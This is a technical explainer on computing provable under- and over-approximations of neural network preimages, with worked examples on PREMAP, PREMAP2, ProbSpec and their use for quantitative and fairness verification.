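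The upper lines, by contrast, are exact only at $z = -2$ and $z = 2$, and the two neurons never reach these values together. At each corner of the square, one neuron receives −2 or 2 and the other receives 0, where the gap is widest. The two gaps sum to at least 1 everywhere on the square. Different upper lines would not help. Any line above the ReLU must be at least 0 at $z = -2$ and at least 2 at $z = 2$, so it must be at least 1 at $z = 0$. The resulting bound on $g$ is at least $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ at every corner. A linear function that is nonnegative at all four corners is nonnegative on the whole square, so this bound can't exclude any part of the square.

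This loss comes from relaxing the neurons one by one. A much better linear upper bound exists, because $g$ is convex and equals 1 at the two right corners of the square and −1 at the two left ones, so $g \le x_1$ on the square. That bound would give the right half of the square, with coverage ratio 1.6, the best that a single polytope can do here.

Whether the under-approximation or the over-approximation is tighter depends on the output set. For the opposite set, $g \le 0$, the two bounds swap roles. The lower bound $2x_1 - 1$ gives the over-approximation $x_1 \le ½$. Its area is 3 and the exact preimage's is 2.75, so the coverage ratio is 1.09. The upper bound $x_1 + 1$ gives the under-approximation $x_1 \le -1$, which is only the left edge of the square.

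Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a sound under-approximation, so the union of several is also sound. For the original output set, $x_1 \ge ½$, $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$ come from three choices of $\alpha$, and their union is exactly the preimage. But the polytopes overlap, and this exactness relies on both output weights being positive. With a negative weight, an upper line enters the lower bound, and no choice of $\alpha$ removes its gap. *PREMAP* therefore looks for one good $\alpha$ per region.

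### Choosing α for volume

Gradient methods can tune $\alpha$, because the bounds depend on it smoothly. Verifiers do this too, but they try to raise the minimum of the lower bound over the box. In the small network that minimum is

$$-1 - 2\max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2),$$

which is highest when both slopes are zero. It then equals −1, the true minimum of $g$, so for a verifier this is a perfect result. As the table shows, the polytope for this choice is empty. The best choice for volume, with both slopes at 1, has a minimum of −3, on the left edge of the square. For a preimage this costs nothing, because the points on the left edge don't belong to it anyway.

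The objective should therefore be the polytope's volume. Computing it exactly is slow in high dimensions, and the specialised tools for it don't readily provide gradients. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) instead draw $N$ points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ uniformly at random from the region and estimate the volume from the share that falls inside the polytope. A point $x_j$ is inside if its smallest constraint value, $\min_i \underline{g}_i(x_j)$, is at least zero.

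This count has no useful gradient, because a small change in $\alpha$ usually moves no sample across the boundary. The method replaces the yes-or-no test with the sigmoid function $\sigma(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at $y = 0$. A point just outside the polytope then adds almost as much to the objective as one just inside, and the objective grows as the boundary moves towards that point.

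The minimum is also awkward, because it has a kink wherever two constraints tie, and elsewhere only the smallest one affects the gradient. The log-sum-exp function,

$$\mathrm{LSE}(y_1, \dots, y_K) = \log \sum_i e^{y_i},$$

is a smooth stand-in for the maximum and exceeds it by at most $\log K$. Changing the signs before and after turns it into a smooth minimum, and the estimated volume becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma\big(-\mathrm{LSE}(-\underline{g}_1(x_j), \dots, -\underline{g}_K(x_j))\big) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(C)}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-\underline{g}_i(x_j)}}.$$

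In the version on the right, a sample contributes nearly 1 if all its constraint values are well above zero, and nearly 0 if even one is far below zero.

Three sample points are enough to see the effect in the small network, where there is only one constraint. Here both neurons share the same $\alpha$:

| Sample | Lower bound, $\alpha = ½$ | Sigmoid | Lower bound, $\alpha = 1$ | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
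| (¾, 0) | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| (¼, 0) | −0.75 | 0.32 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| (−½, 0) | −1.5 | 0.18 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Sum | | 0.94 | | 1.12 |

Raising $\alpha$ makes the bound worse at the third point, but that point was already far from the boundary, so its term in the sum falls only slightly. The sum increases, so the search moves towards $\alpha = 1$. The smoothed sum is a poor estimate of area, since multiplying it by 4/3 gives 1.25 and 1.49, whereas the true areas are 0 and 1. But the search only needs it to show which way to move $\alpha$.

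The result can depend on the starting slopes. If both slopes start at zero, the lower bound is −1 at every sample, and the gradient for each slope depends only on the average of that neuron's input over the samples. This average is close to zero and can have either sign. If it is negative for both neurons, both slopes stay at zero and the polytope stays empty.

For an over-approximation, the search minimises the objective, which uses the upper bounds $\overline{g}_i$. The slopes $\alpha$ affect an upper bound only through neurons with negative coefficients. The small network has none, so changing $\alpha$ does not change its upper bounds. In general, each of the $K$ constraints has its own set of slopes, so a neuron can have a different lower line for each constraint.

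The random samples affect only which $\alpha$ the search returns, and the two inclusion proofs hold for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An unlucky sample therefore makes the under-approximation smaller or the over-approximation larger, but both remain correct. The search must keep $\alpha$ within its limits, so *PREMAP* uses projected gradient descent, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed one. For example, if both slopes were 2, the small network's supposed lower bound would be $4x_1 - 1$, and the polytope $x_1 \ge ¼$ would wrongly contain (¼, 0), where $g = -½$.

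More samples give better polytopes. With too few, the search can overfit, finding slopes that suit the sampled points but not the whole region. Björklund and colleagues draw 10,000 points for the initial region by default and add more when a subregion has too few left. If a user gives some inputs more weight than others, the objective for $\alpha$ also includes those weights, so the search favours polytopes that cover the inputs with more weight.

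### Bounds for the parking network

For "lot 1" in the parking network, write $g_i = y_1 - y_i$ for the three score differences that must be nonnegative. In *PREMAP*, Zhang and colleagues give these bounds:

| Constraint | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $g_2$ | $-4.12x_1 + x_2 + 2.98$ | $-12.23x_1 - x_2 + 15.18$ |
| $g_3$ | $0.33x_1 - x_2 + 0.63$ | $-0.01x_1 - x_2 + 1.18$ |
| $g_4$ | not given | $-1.06x_1 - x_2 + 2.24$ |

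They give the true preimage as the unit square $[0, 1]^2$, the area of lot 1. At the point (0.9, 0.5), which lies in that lot, the bounds show only that $g_2$ is between −0.23 and 3.67, so the point is outside the under-approximation but inside the over-approximation.

The lower bounds on $g_2$ and $g_3$ leave a region of area 0.64 with corners at about (0, 0), (0.72, 0), (0.95, 0.94) and (0, 0.63). The missing bound on $g_4$ can only shrink this region, so the under-approximation covers at most 64% of the preimage. On $[0, 2]^2$, the three upper bounds enclose a five-sided region of area 1.39, so they are informative here, unlike in the small network.

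The paper states $[0, 2]^2$ as the input region, but the bounds can't all be valid there. At (1.15, 2), the lower bound on $g_2$ is 0.24 and the upper bound is −0.88. The bounds don't contradict each other on the unit square, which the 2023 version of the example used as its input region. The lower bounds were probably computed for that smaller region. If so, the under-approximation is still sound, because all of it lies inside the unit square.

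Tuning $\alpha$ for volume moved all three constraint boundaries in this example, enlarging the under-approximation and shrinking the over-approximation. But Zhang and colleagues don't expect a single polytope to be a good approximation in general, and their algorithm then splits the region.

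## What an under-approximation proves and what an over-approximation can prove

For the small network, the linear bounds on the whole square gave an under-approximation that fills 25% of the square and an over-approximation that fills 100%. The exact preimage fills 31.25%. For a larger network, we don't know the exact preimage's share, so any conclusion has to come from the two approximations.

Let $U$ be an under-approximation and $V$ an over-approximation of the same preimage. Then

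$$U \subseteq f_C^{-1}(O) \subseteq V \subseteq C.$$

The network maps every point of $U$ into the output set and no point of $C \setminus V$ into it. A point in $V$ but outside $U$ may or may not map into the output set. For example, let $U$ be the region $x_1 \ge ½$ and $V$ the right half of the square. The points (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0) are both in $V$ but outside $U$. At the first, $g = 0.1$, so it belongs to the upper arm of the preimage. At the second, $g = -0.6$, so it lies outside the preimage, in the false region. One can check a single point by running the network, but the approximations determine the result for infinitely many points at once.

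The same inclusions put the volumes in order:

$$\mathrm{vol}(U) \le \mathrm{vol}(f_C^{-1}(O)) \le \mathrm{vol}(V).$$

Deleting a polytope from an under-approximation leaves it correct but smaller, whereas deleting one from an over-approximation can make it wrong, because that polytope may have contained part of the preimage. PREMAP2, the algorithm of Björklund and colleagues, therefore uses a different shortcut for each to save time. It drops a subregion from an under-approximation if none of the random samples there belong to the preimage, and it keeps the whole subregion in an over-approximation if all of them do. Misleading samples can then make the result looser, but not incorrect.

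Adding up the volumes of polytopes in an under-approximation is sure to give a lower bound on the preimage's volume only if the polytopes don't overlap. The three polytopes whose union is exactly the small network's preimage do overlap. Their areas are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, or 50% of the square, but the preimage covers only 31.25%. For an over-approximation, double counting only makes the upper bound looser.

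### Confirming and refuting a quantitative property

Suppose someone claims that the network maps at least a proportion $p$ of the input region $C$ into the output set. The claim is true if $\mathrm{vol}(U) \ge p \cdot \mathrm{vol}(C)$ and false if $\mathrm{vol}(V) < p \cdot \mathrm{vol}(C)$. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The 25% from the small network's under-approximation confirms "at least 20%". The over-approximation refutes nothing, since it is the whole square. The tighter bound $g \le x_1$ reduces it to 50%, which is enough to refute "at least 60%":

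| Claim | Truth | Verdict from 25% and 100% | Verdict from 25% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 20% | true | confirmed | confirmed |
| at least 30% | true | unknown | unknown |
| at least 40% | false | unknown | unknown |
| at least 60% | false | unknown | refuted |

Treating the over-approximation as the preimage would give a wrong answer on the third row. Both 100% and 50% exceed 40%, so the claim would seem to hold, but much of that area lies outside the preimage.

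Zhang and colleagues have this danger in mind when they write that over-approximations cannot be used for sound quantitative verification. An over-approximation can't confirm a claim of the form "at least $p$", but it can refute one, so their statement is too strong. They define an algorithm as sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm returns True, and refuting properties is consistent with that definition.

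Their algorithm returns False only after it has split every unstable neuron, at which point the under-approximation equals the preimage. On a large network it will usually hit its iteration limit first and return Unknown. An over-approximation can disprove a claim much more quickly. For example, the claim that $g \le 0$ on at least 80% of the square is false, since the true share is 68.75%. The first under-approximation for this output set was an edge, with area zero, but the first over-approximation, $x_1 \le ½$, fills 75% of the square and so refutes the claim without any splitting.

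Using an upper bound to disprove a property also predates this line of work. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) checks whether a program treats two groups fairly. In its introductory example, a decision tree hires applicants who attended a top-five college or have a lot of experience relative to their college's rank. The tree doesn't use ethnicity, but members of the minority tend to have attended lower-ranked colleges. The program counts as fair if the minority's hiring rate, divided by the majority's, exceeds 0.9. The paper's tool, FairSquare, gradually tightens a lower and an upper bound on this ratio. The upper bound fell below 0.9, which proved the program unfair. When the program was changed to give experience five times the weight, the lower bound rose above 0.9, which proved the new version fair.

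### Which direction suits which question

| Question | Set to approximate | Direction | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From which states is a collision impossible? | states that lead to a collision | over | every state outside is safe |
| Which altered images does a classifier still get right? | preimage of the correct class | under | the classifier is right on every image inside |
| Which inputs does a detector reject as unfamiliar? | inputs it accepts | over | the detector rejects every input outside |
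| Do at least 90% of inputs get the right output? | preimage of the right output | under | yes, if its volume reaches 90% |
| Do at most 1% of inputs get a dangerous output? | preimage of the dangerous output | over | yes, if its volume is at most 1% |

Using an under-approximation of the collision states to answer the first question could be fatal, because a state outside it may also lead to a collision. The states inside it certainly lead to one, which makes it useful for debugging. For the third question, a certified outlier is an input that the detector is proven to reject, whether or not it really is unusual.

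An over-approximation of a set's preimage always gives an under-approximation of the complement's preimage, and vice versa. For example, the states outside an over-approximation of the collision states form an under-approximation of the safe states. With a single output inequality, this takes no extra work because the same linear bound applies to both sets, as it did for $g \ge 0$ and $g \le 0$ in the small network.

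With several inequalities this is less convenient, because the opposite of "class 1 beats all three others" is "at least one other class beats class 1", which is a union of conditions. To compare their method with the tool of Kotha and colleagues, which natively produces only over-approximations, Zhang and colleagues over-approximated the inputs that violate each inequality and took the remaining inputs as the under-approximation. The result is correct, but it is the complement of a union of polytopes rather than a list of disjoint polytopes.

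### What both directions together add

$U$ and $V$ together divide the input region into three parts. Points in $U$ are certainly in the preimage, points outside $V$ are certainly not, and points in $V$ but not in $U$ are undecided. For the small network, with the right half of the square as $V$, these parts make up 25%, 50% and 25% of the region. For the detector of familiar inputs, Kotha and colleagues could certify outliers from an over-approximation, and Björklund and colleagues also certify non-outliers from an under-approximation.

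The pair also bounds the coverage ratios when the preimage's exact volume is unknown. The preimage's volume is between $\mathrm{vol}(U)$ and $\mathrm{vol}(V)$, so the coverage ratio of $U$ is at least $\mathrm{vol}(U)/\mathrm{vol}(V)$ and that of $V$ is at most $\mathrm{vol}(V)/\mathrm{vol}(U)$. In the small network these bounds are 0.5 and 2, while the true ratios are 0.8 and 1.6. The bounds are loose here, but they are guaranteed to hold if $\mathrm{vol}(U)$ and $\mathrm{vol}(V)$ are computed exactly.

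Some questions require both an under-approximation and an over-approximation. For example, FairSquare needs a lower bound on the minority's hiring rate and an upper bound on the majority's to prove that a program treats the two groups fairly. To prove that the program is unfair, it needs an upper bound on the minority's rate and a lower bound on the majority's.

### Three quantitative verification runs

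Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on three controllers. For each, they chose a box of inputs where one output is clearly appropriate and asked whether the network gives that output on at least 90% of the box.

| Task | Situation | Appropriate output | Share reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | intruder below and descending, own aircraft climbing | "Clear of Conflict" | 90.8% | 5.6 s |
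| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | cart right of centre and moving right, pole tilted slightly right | push left | 90.0% | 12.1 s |
| Lunarlander (landing a spacecraft) | left of the pad, moving right, descending fast | fire main engine | 90.0% | 429 s |

The collision-avoidance network has 21 hidden neurons, while the other two networks each have two layers of 64. Lunarlander has eight inputs, twice as many as Cartpole.

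The controllers may also give the desired output in the remaining 10% or so. The algorithm stops once the under-approximation reaches the required share, so the true share could be anything from there up to 100%. An over-approximation smaller than the box would show that the network gives a different output somewhere in the box. The shares also weight every situation in the box equally, although a real aircraft or cart would encounter some far more often than others.

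### The polytopes are certain, but their volumes are usually estimates

The network provably maps every point of an under-approximation into the output set. A statement such as "at least 90%" also requires the under-approximation's volume. The verification algorithm of Zhang and colleagues estimates this volume by random sampling and compares the estimate with the required volume. Their soundness proof is valid for exact volumes, but the algorithm as written can return True for a false property if the estimate is too high.

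The algorithm is more likely to accept a false claim when the under-approximation is closer to the preimage. Take the claim that $g \ge 0$ on at least 31.5% of the square, which is barely false. The algorithm accepts it if at least 3,150 of 10,000 random points fall inside the under-approximation. With the first under-approximation, about 2,500 do, and reaching 3,150 practically never happens. If the under-approximation equals the preimage, the expected number is 3,125, and the chance of getting 3,150 or more is about 30%.

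Two of the runs above ended at 90.0%, exactly at the threshold. If those volumes came from 10,000 uniform samples, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, and the exact volume could easily be 89.8%. In that case the run wouldn't have proved the property, though the property could still be true, since the under-approximation may miss part of the preimage.

Sampling can't prove full coverage. For an image of a handwritten digit with noise of up to 0.04 on each pixel, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found two polytopes in 3 seconds that cover 100% of the region "up to sampling error". Even if all 10,000 samples lie inside the polytopes, it remains plausible at the 95% confidence level that about 0.03% of the region is uncovered, and a single misclassified image there would make the ordinary property false. Showing that the linear lower bounds are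 nonnegative on the whole region would prove full coverage without sampling.

If the input set is a polytope other than a box, the algorithm encloses it in a box and adds the polytope's inequalities to the output conditions. It then also has to estimate the input set's volume. An estimate that is too low lowers the threshold, which makes the algorithm more likely to incorrectly return True.

Why not compute the volumes exactly? In two dimensions this is easy, since one can list a polygon's corners. In $d$ dimensions, even a unit box cut by one inequality $a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d \le b$ with positive coefficients has the volume

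$$\frac{1}{d!\,a_1 \cdots a_d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1, \dots, d\}} (-1)^{|S|} \max\Big(0,\; b - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big)^d.$$

The sum has one term for every corner of the box, so it has $2^d$ terms. That's four for $d = 2$, but about $10^{236}$ for an image with 784 pixels. Better algorithms exist for special cases, but computing the volume of a polytope is #P-hard in general, as is counting the inputs in a preimage.

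Sampling avoids this growth. If a set fills a share $s$ of a box, $N$ uniform samples estimate $s$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

### Boxes have exact volumes

The volume of a box in any number of dimensions is the product of its side lengths. If some inputs are more likely than others but the coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each coordinate lies in its interval. Albarghouthi and colleagues use boxes for this reason.

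Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, combine boxes with the linear bounds from the previous section. Björklund and colleagues call this method ProbSpec. It begins with the whole input region and the trivial statement that the probability of the preimage lies between 0 and 1. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Select the boxes with the highest probability.
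2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the output for each box.
3. If the lower bound is at least zero, the whole box belongs to the preimage. Add its probability to the lower limit.
4. If the upper bound is negative, no part of the box belongs to the preimage. Subtract its probability from the upper limit.
5. Otherwise, split the box along one input coordinate and put both parts back in the list.

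The boxes from step 3 form an under-approximation, and everything except the boxes from step 4 forms an over-approximation. One run therefore produces both approximations, and both are valid no matter when it stops.

For the small network, suppose the method has divided the square into 16 equal boxes with sides of ½. The four with $x_1 \ge ½$ lie entirely in the preimage, and six on the left have a negative upper bound, so they lie outside it. The preimage therefore fills between 4/16 and 10/16 of the square, or 25% to 62.5%. Of the six undecided boxes, four touch the preimage only along an edge or at a corner. The preimage's slanted edges cross the other two, so some boxes will remain undecided however often the method splits them.

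Boetius and colleagues applied the method to three ACAS Xu networks to find out how often each violates a safety property when every situation is equally likely:

| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Limits after 10 s | Limits after 1 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{4,3}$ | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| $N_{4,9}$ | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% |
| $N_{5,8}$ | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% |

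The exact rates come from a tool by Marzari and colleagues, who ran it on faster hardware. A rough interval may be enough for some questions. For the first network, we can confirm after ten seconds that the violation rate is at most 3%. After an hour, we can conclude from the upper limit that the rate is at most 2%, and from the lower limit that it is above 1%.

ProbSpec can also handle dependent inputs. The probability of a box can still be computed exactly when the inputs follow a Bayesian network, which describes how the distribution of each variable depends on others. For a normal distribution with correlated coordinates, one can start with independent coordinates and introduce the correlations through a linear layer added in front of the neural network. Boxes can also be infinitely long, because an interval such as "60 and above" has a well-defined probability.

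These advantages depend on splitting only along input coordinates. The fastest ordinary verifiers split by the sign of a neuron's input, which produces regions with slanted boundaries. According to Boetius and colleagues, integrating over such regions takes a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues also don't account for rounding errors in the computed probabilities, so their bounds are guaranteed only for exact arithmetic.

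### Confidence intervals for sampled volumes

PREMAP2 does split on neurons, so it has to sample. Each split divides the samples in a region between two subregions, and their shares estimate how the region's volume divides. If a subregion results from $u$ splits, and $n_k^*$ of the $n_k$ samples at the $k$-th split fall on its side, its estimated volume is

$$\mathrm{vol}(C) \cdot \frac{n_1^*}{n_1} \cdots \frac{n_u^*}{n_u}.$$

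After several splits, few of the original samples remain, so the algorithm draws new ones. It first samples from the box and discards points outside the subregion. When too few points are left, it switches to hit-and-run sampling, which starts at a point inside a polytope around the subregion, picks a random direction, and jumps to a random position on the line segment that runs through the polytope in that direction. Successive points are close to each other, so the algorithm makes several jumps for every point it records.

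Björklund and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure the uncertainty of the resulting volumes. They draw a new set of the same size from the existing samples, with replacement, and recompute the volume from it. They repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and take the range of the middle 90% of the results as a 90% confidence interval. The volumes on the two sides of a split are linked because each point falls on only one side, so they use the same resampled sets for both sides and add up the volumes within each repetition before computing the interval.

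With 2,000 samples, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most of the image tasks, probably in part because the preimage in these tasks often fills nearly the whole region. For a set that fills 25% of a box, 2,000 uniform samples give a 90% interval about 3.2 percentage points wide.

Björklund and colleagues also found that ordinary volume estimates fall inside the bootstrap intervals at least 90% of the time. But this compares two sampled quantities, so it doesn't show how often the intervals contain the true volume. The bootstrap also has a known weakness when all 2,000 samples lie inside the approximation. Every resampled set then lies inside it too, and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though the samples could easily have missed an uncovered 0.1%.

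A simple repair for quantitative verification is to return True only if the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the required share. The answer can still be wrong, but the user chooses the probability of error. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) takes this approach to fairness with a sampling tool, VeriFair. The paper acknowledges that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory, because FairSquare never gives a wrong answer, but reports that VeriFair's permitted error was too small to meaningfully affect its results.

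### A fairness experiment with both methods

Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 and ProbSpec on two neural networks that predict whether a person has a high income. The smaller has three inputs and two hidden neurons, and the larger has five inputs and hidden layers of ten and five neurons. Neither receives the person's sex as an input. The task is to determine how often each network predicts a high income for women and for men in a population described by a Bayesian network.

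| Network | Method | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's | Men's rate − women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller | PREMAP2 | 0.584 | 0.695 | 0.840 | 0.111 |
| smaller | ProbSpec | 0.564–0.574 | 0.678–0.688 | 0.820–0.847 | 0.104–0.124 |
| larger | PREMAP2 | 0.511–0.532 | 0.669–0.685 | 0.746–0.795 | 0.137–0.174 |
| larger | ProbSpec | 0.464–0.554 | 0.633–0.708 | 0.655–0.875 | 0.079–0.244 |

(The last two columns follow from the published rates. The PREMAP2 figures are averages over several runs.)

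On the smaller network, PREMAP2 split both neurons, so its polytopes describe the preimage exactly and its lower and upper estimates coincide. But its estimate for men, 0.695, lies outside ProbSpec's interval of 0.678 to 0.688. Because the polytopes are exact, the discrepancy must come from the volume estimates.

PREMAP2 draws samples uniformly and then weights each one by how likely such a person is in the population. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the others hardly count. The effective sample size measures this:

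$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are equal. If only two of ten samples have nonzero weight, and those weights are equal, it is two. For men it was about 7% of the actual number, which Björklund and colleagues call small but acceptable because they consider values below 1% a warning sign. With the default of 10,000 initial samples, 7% corresponds to about 690 effective samples and a standard error of about 0.018. The reported spread between runs was similar, at ±0.015. The gap between 0.695 and 0.688 is well within this spread, so sampling error is enough to explain it.

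The input limits may also have contributed. The original benchmark leaves every input except sex unbounded, which suits ProbSpec but makes uniform sampling impossible. Even with very wide limits, most samples would represent extremely unlikely people. Björklund and colleagues therefore chose limits closer to the range of the data and used them for both methods, so the rates describe only the part of the population within those limits. PREMAP2's weighted average automatically rescales the probabilities so that this part totals 100%. If ProbSpec's probabilities were not rescaled in the same way, they would be slightly too low, and both of its intervals for the smaller network do lie below PREMAP2's estimates.

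Whether the networks are fair depends on the criterion, and the published account is inconsistent. Björklund and colleagues say that the difference between the groups is below the threshold of 0.15 on the smaller network and that the larger network always violates the threshold. But their comparison of women's upper estimate with men's lower one gives a difference of only 0.137 for the larger network, which is also below the threshold. Albarghouthi and colleagues, whose population model this is, instead require the ratio of the two rates to exceed 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Both networks fail this test, because the larger network's ratio is at most 0.795 and ProbSpec's most favourable ratio for the smaller one is 0.847.

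A minimum ratio of 0.8, which Boetius and colleagues call a common choice, would reproduce both published verdicts, though only narrowly for the larger network. The estimates for that network also vary between runs. If women's upper estimate rises by its reported spread of 0.029 and men's lower estimate falls by its reported spread of 0.012, the ratio becomes 0.854 and the network passes both ratio tests. ProbSpec's bounds on this network don't depend on samples, but after ten minutes they were still too wide to decide any of the three tests.

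## Splitting the input region to tighten the approximation

On the whole square, linear bounds produced an under-approximation of the small network's preimage with coverage ratio 0.8 and an over-approximation that covers the entire square. Bounds are tighter on smaller regions, where fewer neurons are unstable. PREMAP, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, therefore splits the input region and builds a polytope for each part.

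### The PREMAP loop

The algorithm keeps a queue of subregions, each with its own polytope and a priority. At the start the queue contains only the input region $C$. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take the subregion with the highest priority out of the queue.
2. Split it in two, either at the midpoint of one input coordinate (input splitting) or by the sign of one neuron's input (neuron splitting).
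3. Compute linear bounds on each part and tune them for volume, which gives one polytope per part.
4. Put both parts into the queue with their polytopes and new priorities.

The algorithm stops when the estimated total volume of the polytopes reaches a target or after a set number of rounds, then returns all polytopes in the queue.

The priority of a subregion $S$ is the estimated volume between its polytope and the exact preimage. With $N$ random samples from $S$, this is for an under-approximation

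$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(S)}{N}\,\big(\text{samples in the preimage} - \text{samples in the polytope}\big),$$

and for an over-approximation the same difference the other way round. Running the network on a sample shows whether it belongs to the preimage, so the estimate is cheap. A large subregion with a poor polytope comes first, while a subregion whose polytope is already exact has priority zero.

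The union of the polytopes is an under-approximation (or over-approximation) of the whole preimage after every round, so the user can stop the loop at any time. This holds because the subregions in the queue always cover $C$ without overlapping, and each polytope is correct on its own subregion. An unlucky sample can make the algorithm choose the wrong subregion or stop too early or too late, but it can't make a polytope incorrect.

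### Two neuron splits make the small network exact

Suppose the algorithm splits the small network's square on $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$. The diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ cuts the square into two triangles of area 2. On the upper right one, the first neuron is active and outputs $z_1$. On the lower left one, it is inactive and outputs zero. The input of the second neuron still ranges from −2 to 2 on both triangles, so its lines stay the same. With a lower slope of 1 for that neuron, the bounds are as follows:

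| Part | Lower bound on $g$ | Area inside | Upper bound on $g$ | Area outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | $z_1 + z_2 - 1 = 2x_1 - 1$ | 0.875 | $z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2 = \tfrac32 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | 1.67 |
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $z_2 - 1 = x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | 0.25 | $\tfrac12 z_2 = \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)$ | 1 |
| Total | | 1.125 | | 2.67 |

("Area inside" is the area of the under-approximation and "area outside" that of the over-approximation.)

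The exact preimage has area 1 in the first part and 0.25 in the second. The under-approximation is therefore exact on the lower left triangle, and its gap of 0.125 lies entirely in the upper right one. The algorithm splits the upper right triangle next, on $z_2$. Both neurons are then stable there, so the bounds equal $g$ and the total area of the under-approximation rises to 1.25. The result consists of three polytopes, because the lower left triangle was not split again.

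For the over-approximation, the gaps are 0.67 and 0.75, so the lower left triangle, which has the larger gap, is split first. Splitting it on $z_2$ reduces the total area to 1.92 and the coverage ratio to 1.53. Splitting the other triangle then makes the over-approximation exact as well.

| Neurons split | Under-approximation | Ratio | Over-approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 |
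| $z_1$ | 1.125 | 0.90 | 2.67 | 2.13 |
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

In any ReLU network, once every neuron is stable on a subregion, no relaxation is left, and the polytope is exactly the part of the preimage in that subregion. A network has finitely many neurons, so neuron splitting reaches this point after finitely many rounds. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that their quantitative verification algorithm is complete, meaning that it always reaches a correct verdict if the number of rounds is not limited. In the worst case, however, the algorithm enumerates the activation patterns, so completeness is mostly a theoretical guarantee.

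For input splitting, they prove only soundness. The diagonals of the square cross some of the boxes however small the boxes are, so some boxes always have an unstable neuron.

### Choosing an input coordinate

A common rule in verification is to halve the longest side of the box. Zhang and colleagues found that this improves the volume slowly, so they choose the coordinate greedily instead. They try every coordinate, build the two polytopes that each split would produce, and keep the best split. In the 2023 version, the best split is the one whose polytopes have the largest total volume.

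This rule often gives no reason to prefer one split over another. In the small network, cutting the square at either $x_1 = 0$ or $x_2 = 0$ leaves the under-approximation with an area of 1. In larger networks, the first polytopes are often empty and remain empty whichever split is chosen.

The later version therefore replaces the count of samples inside the polytopes with the sigmoid sum that also tunes $\alpha$. A split that moves the boundary closer to the preimage now gets a better score even if the volume hasn't changed yet. For the small network, the smoothed volume is about 1.54 for the cut at $x_1 = 0$ and 1.55 for the cut at $x_2 = 0$, so the cut at $x_2 = 0$ scores slightly better. Two more cuts, at $x_2 = ½$ and $x_2 = -½$, then make the under-approximation exact, with areas of 1.125 and 1.25. Smoothing roughly halved the average computing time on Zhang and colleagues' control tasks.

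A few boxes are enough here because the polytopes inside them can have slanted sides, whereas ProbSpec accepts or rejects only whole boxes.

### Why images need neuron splitting

Greedy input splitting builds two polytopes for every coordinate it tries, so it builds four for the small network and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. Zhang and colleagues report that the intermediate results can easily exceed a graphics card's memory.

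Even with unlimited memory, halving one pixel's range would barely tighten the approximation. Suppose every pixel can vary by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, and a neuron in the first layer weights the pixels by $w_1, \dots, w_d$. The neuron's input then has a range of width $2\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Halving the range of pixel $k$ reduces this width by $\epsilon |w_k|$. If all 784 weights have the same size, the width shrinks by only 0.06%, so hardly any neuron becomes stable. Halving every pixel's range once would help much more, but it would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

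Neuron splitting avoids this problem because each split removes the whole relaxation error of one neuron, no matter how many inputs the network has. PREMAP chooses the neuron that divides the subregion most evenly, because a very uneven split would leave one part almost as large as the original. It runs the network once on the samples, counts how many make each unstable neuron's input positive, and picks the neuron whose positive and non-positive counts are closest. Verifiers usually pick the neuron that most improves the worst-case bound, which is only weakly related to volume.

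With few inputs, input splitting usually works better than neuron splitting. One cut through a small box can stabilise many neurons, whereas a neuron split is only sure to stabilise one. On one cart-pole balancing task, input splitting needed 3 polytopes and neuron splitting needed 106. The small network is an exception because it has only two neurons. In PREMAP, the user chooses one kind of split for each run.

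### When a split can make the result worse

Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting a region never reduces the total volume of an under-approximation, because the two new polytopes together contain the old one. They note that the proof holds when the slopes are not optimised on random samples (stochastic optimisation). The proof works because neurons have narrower ranges on a smaller region. A neuron's upper bounding line over a narrower range is never higher than the old one on that range, and a neuron that has become stable needs no bounding lines.

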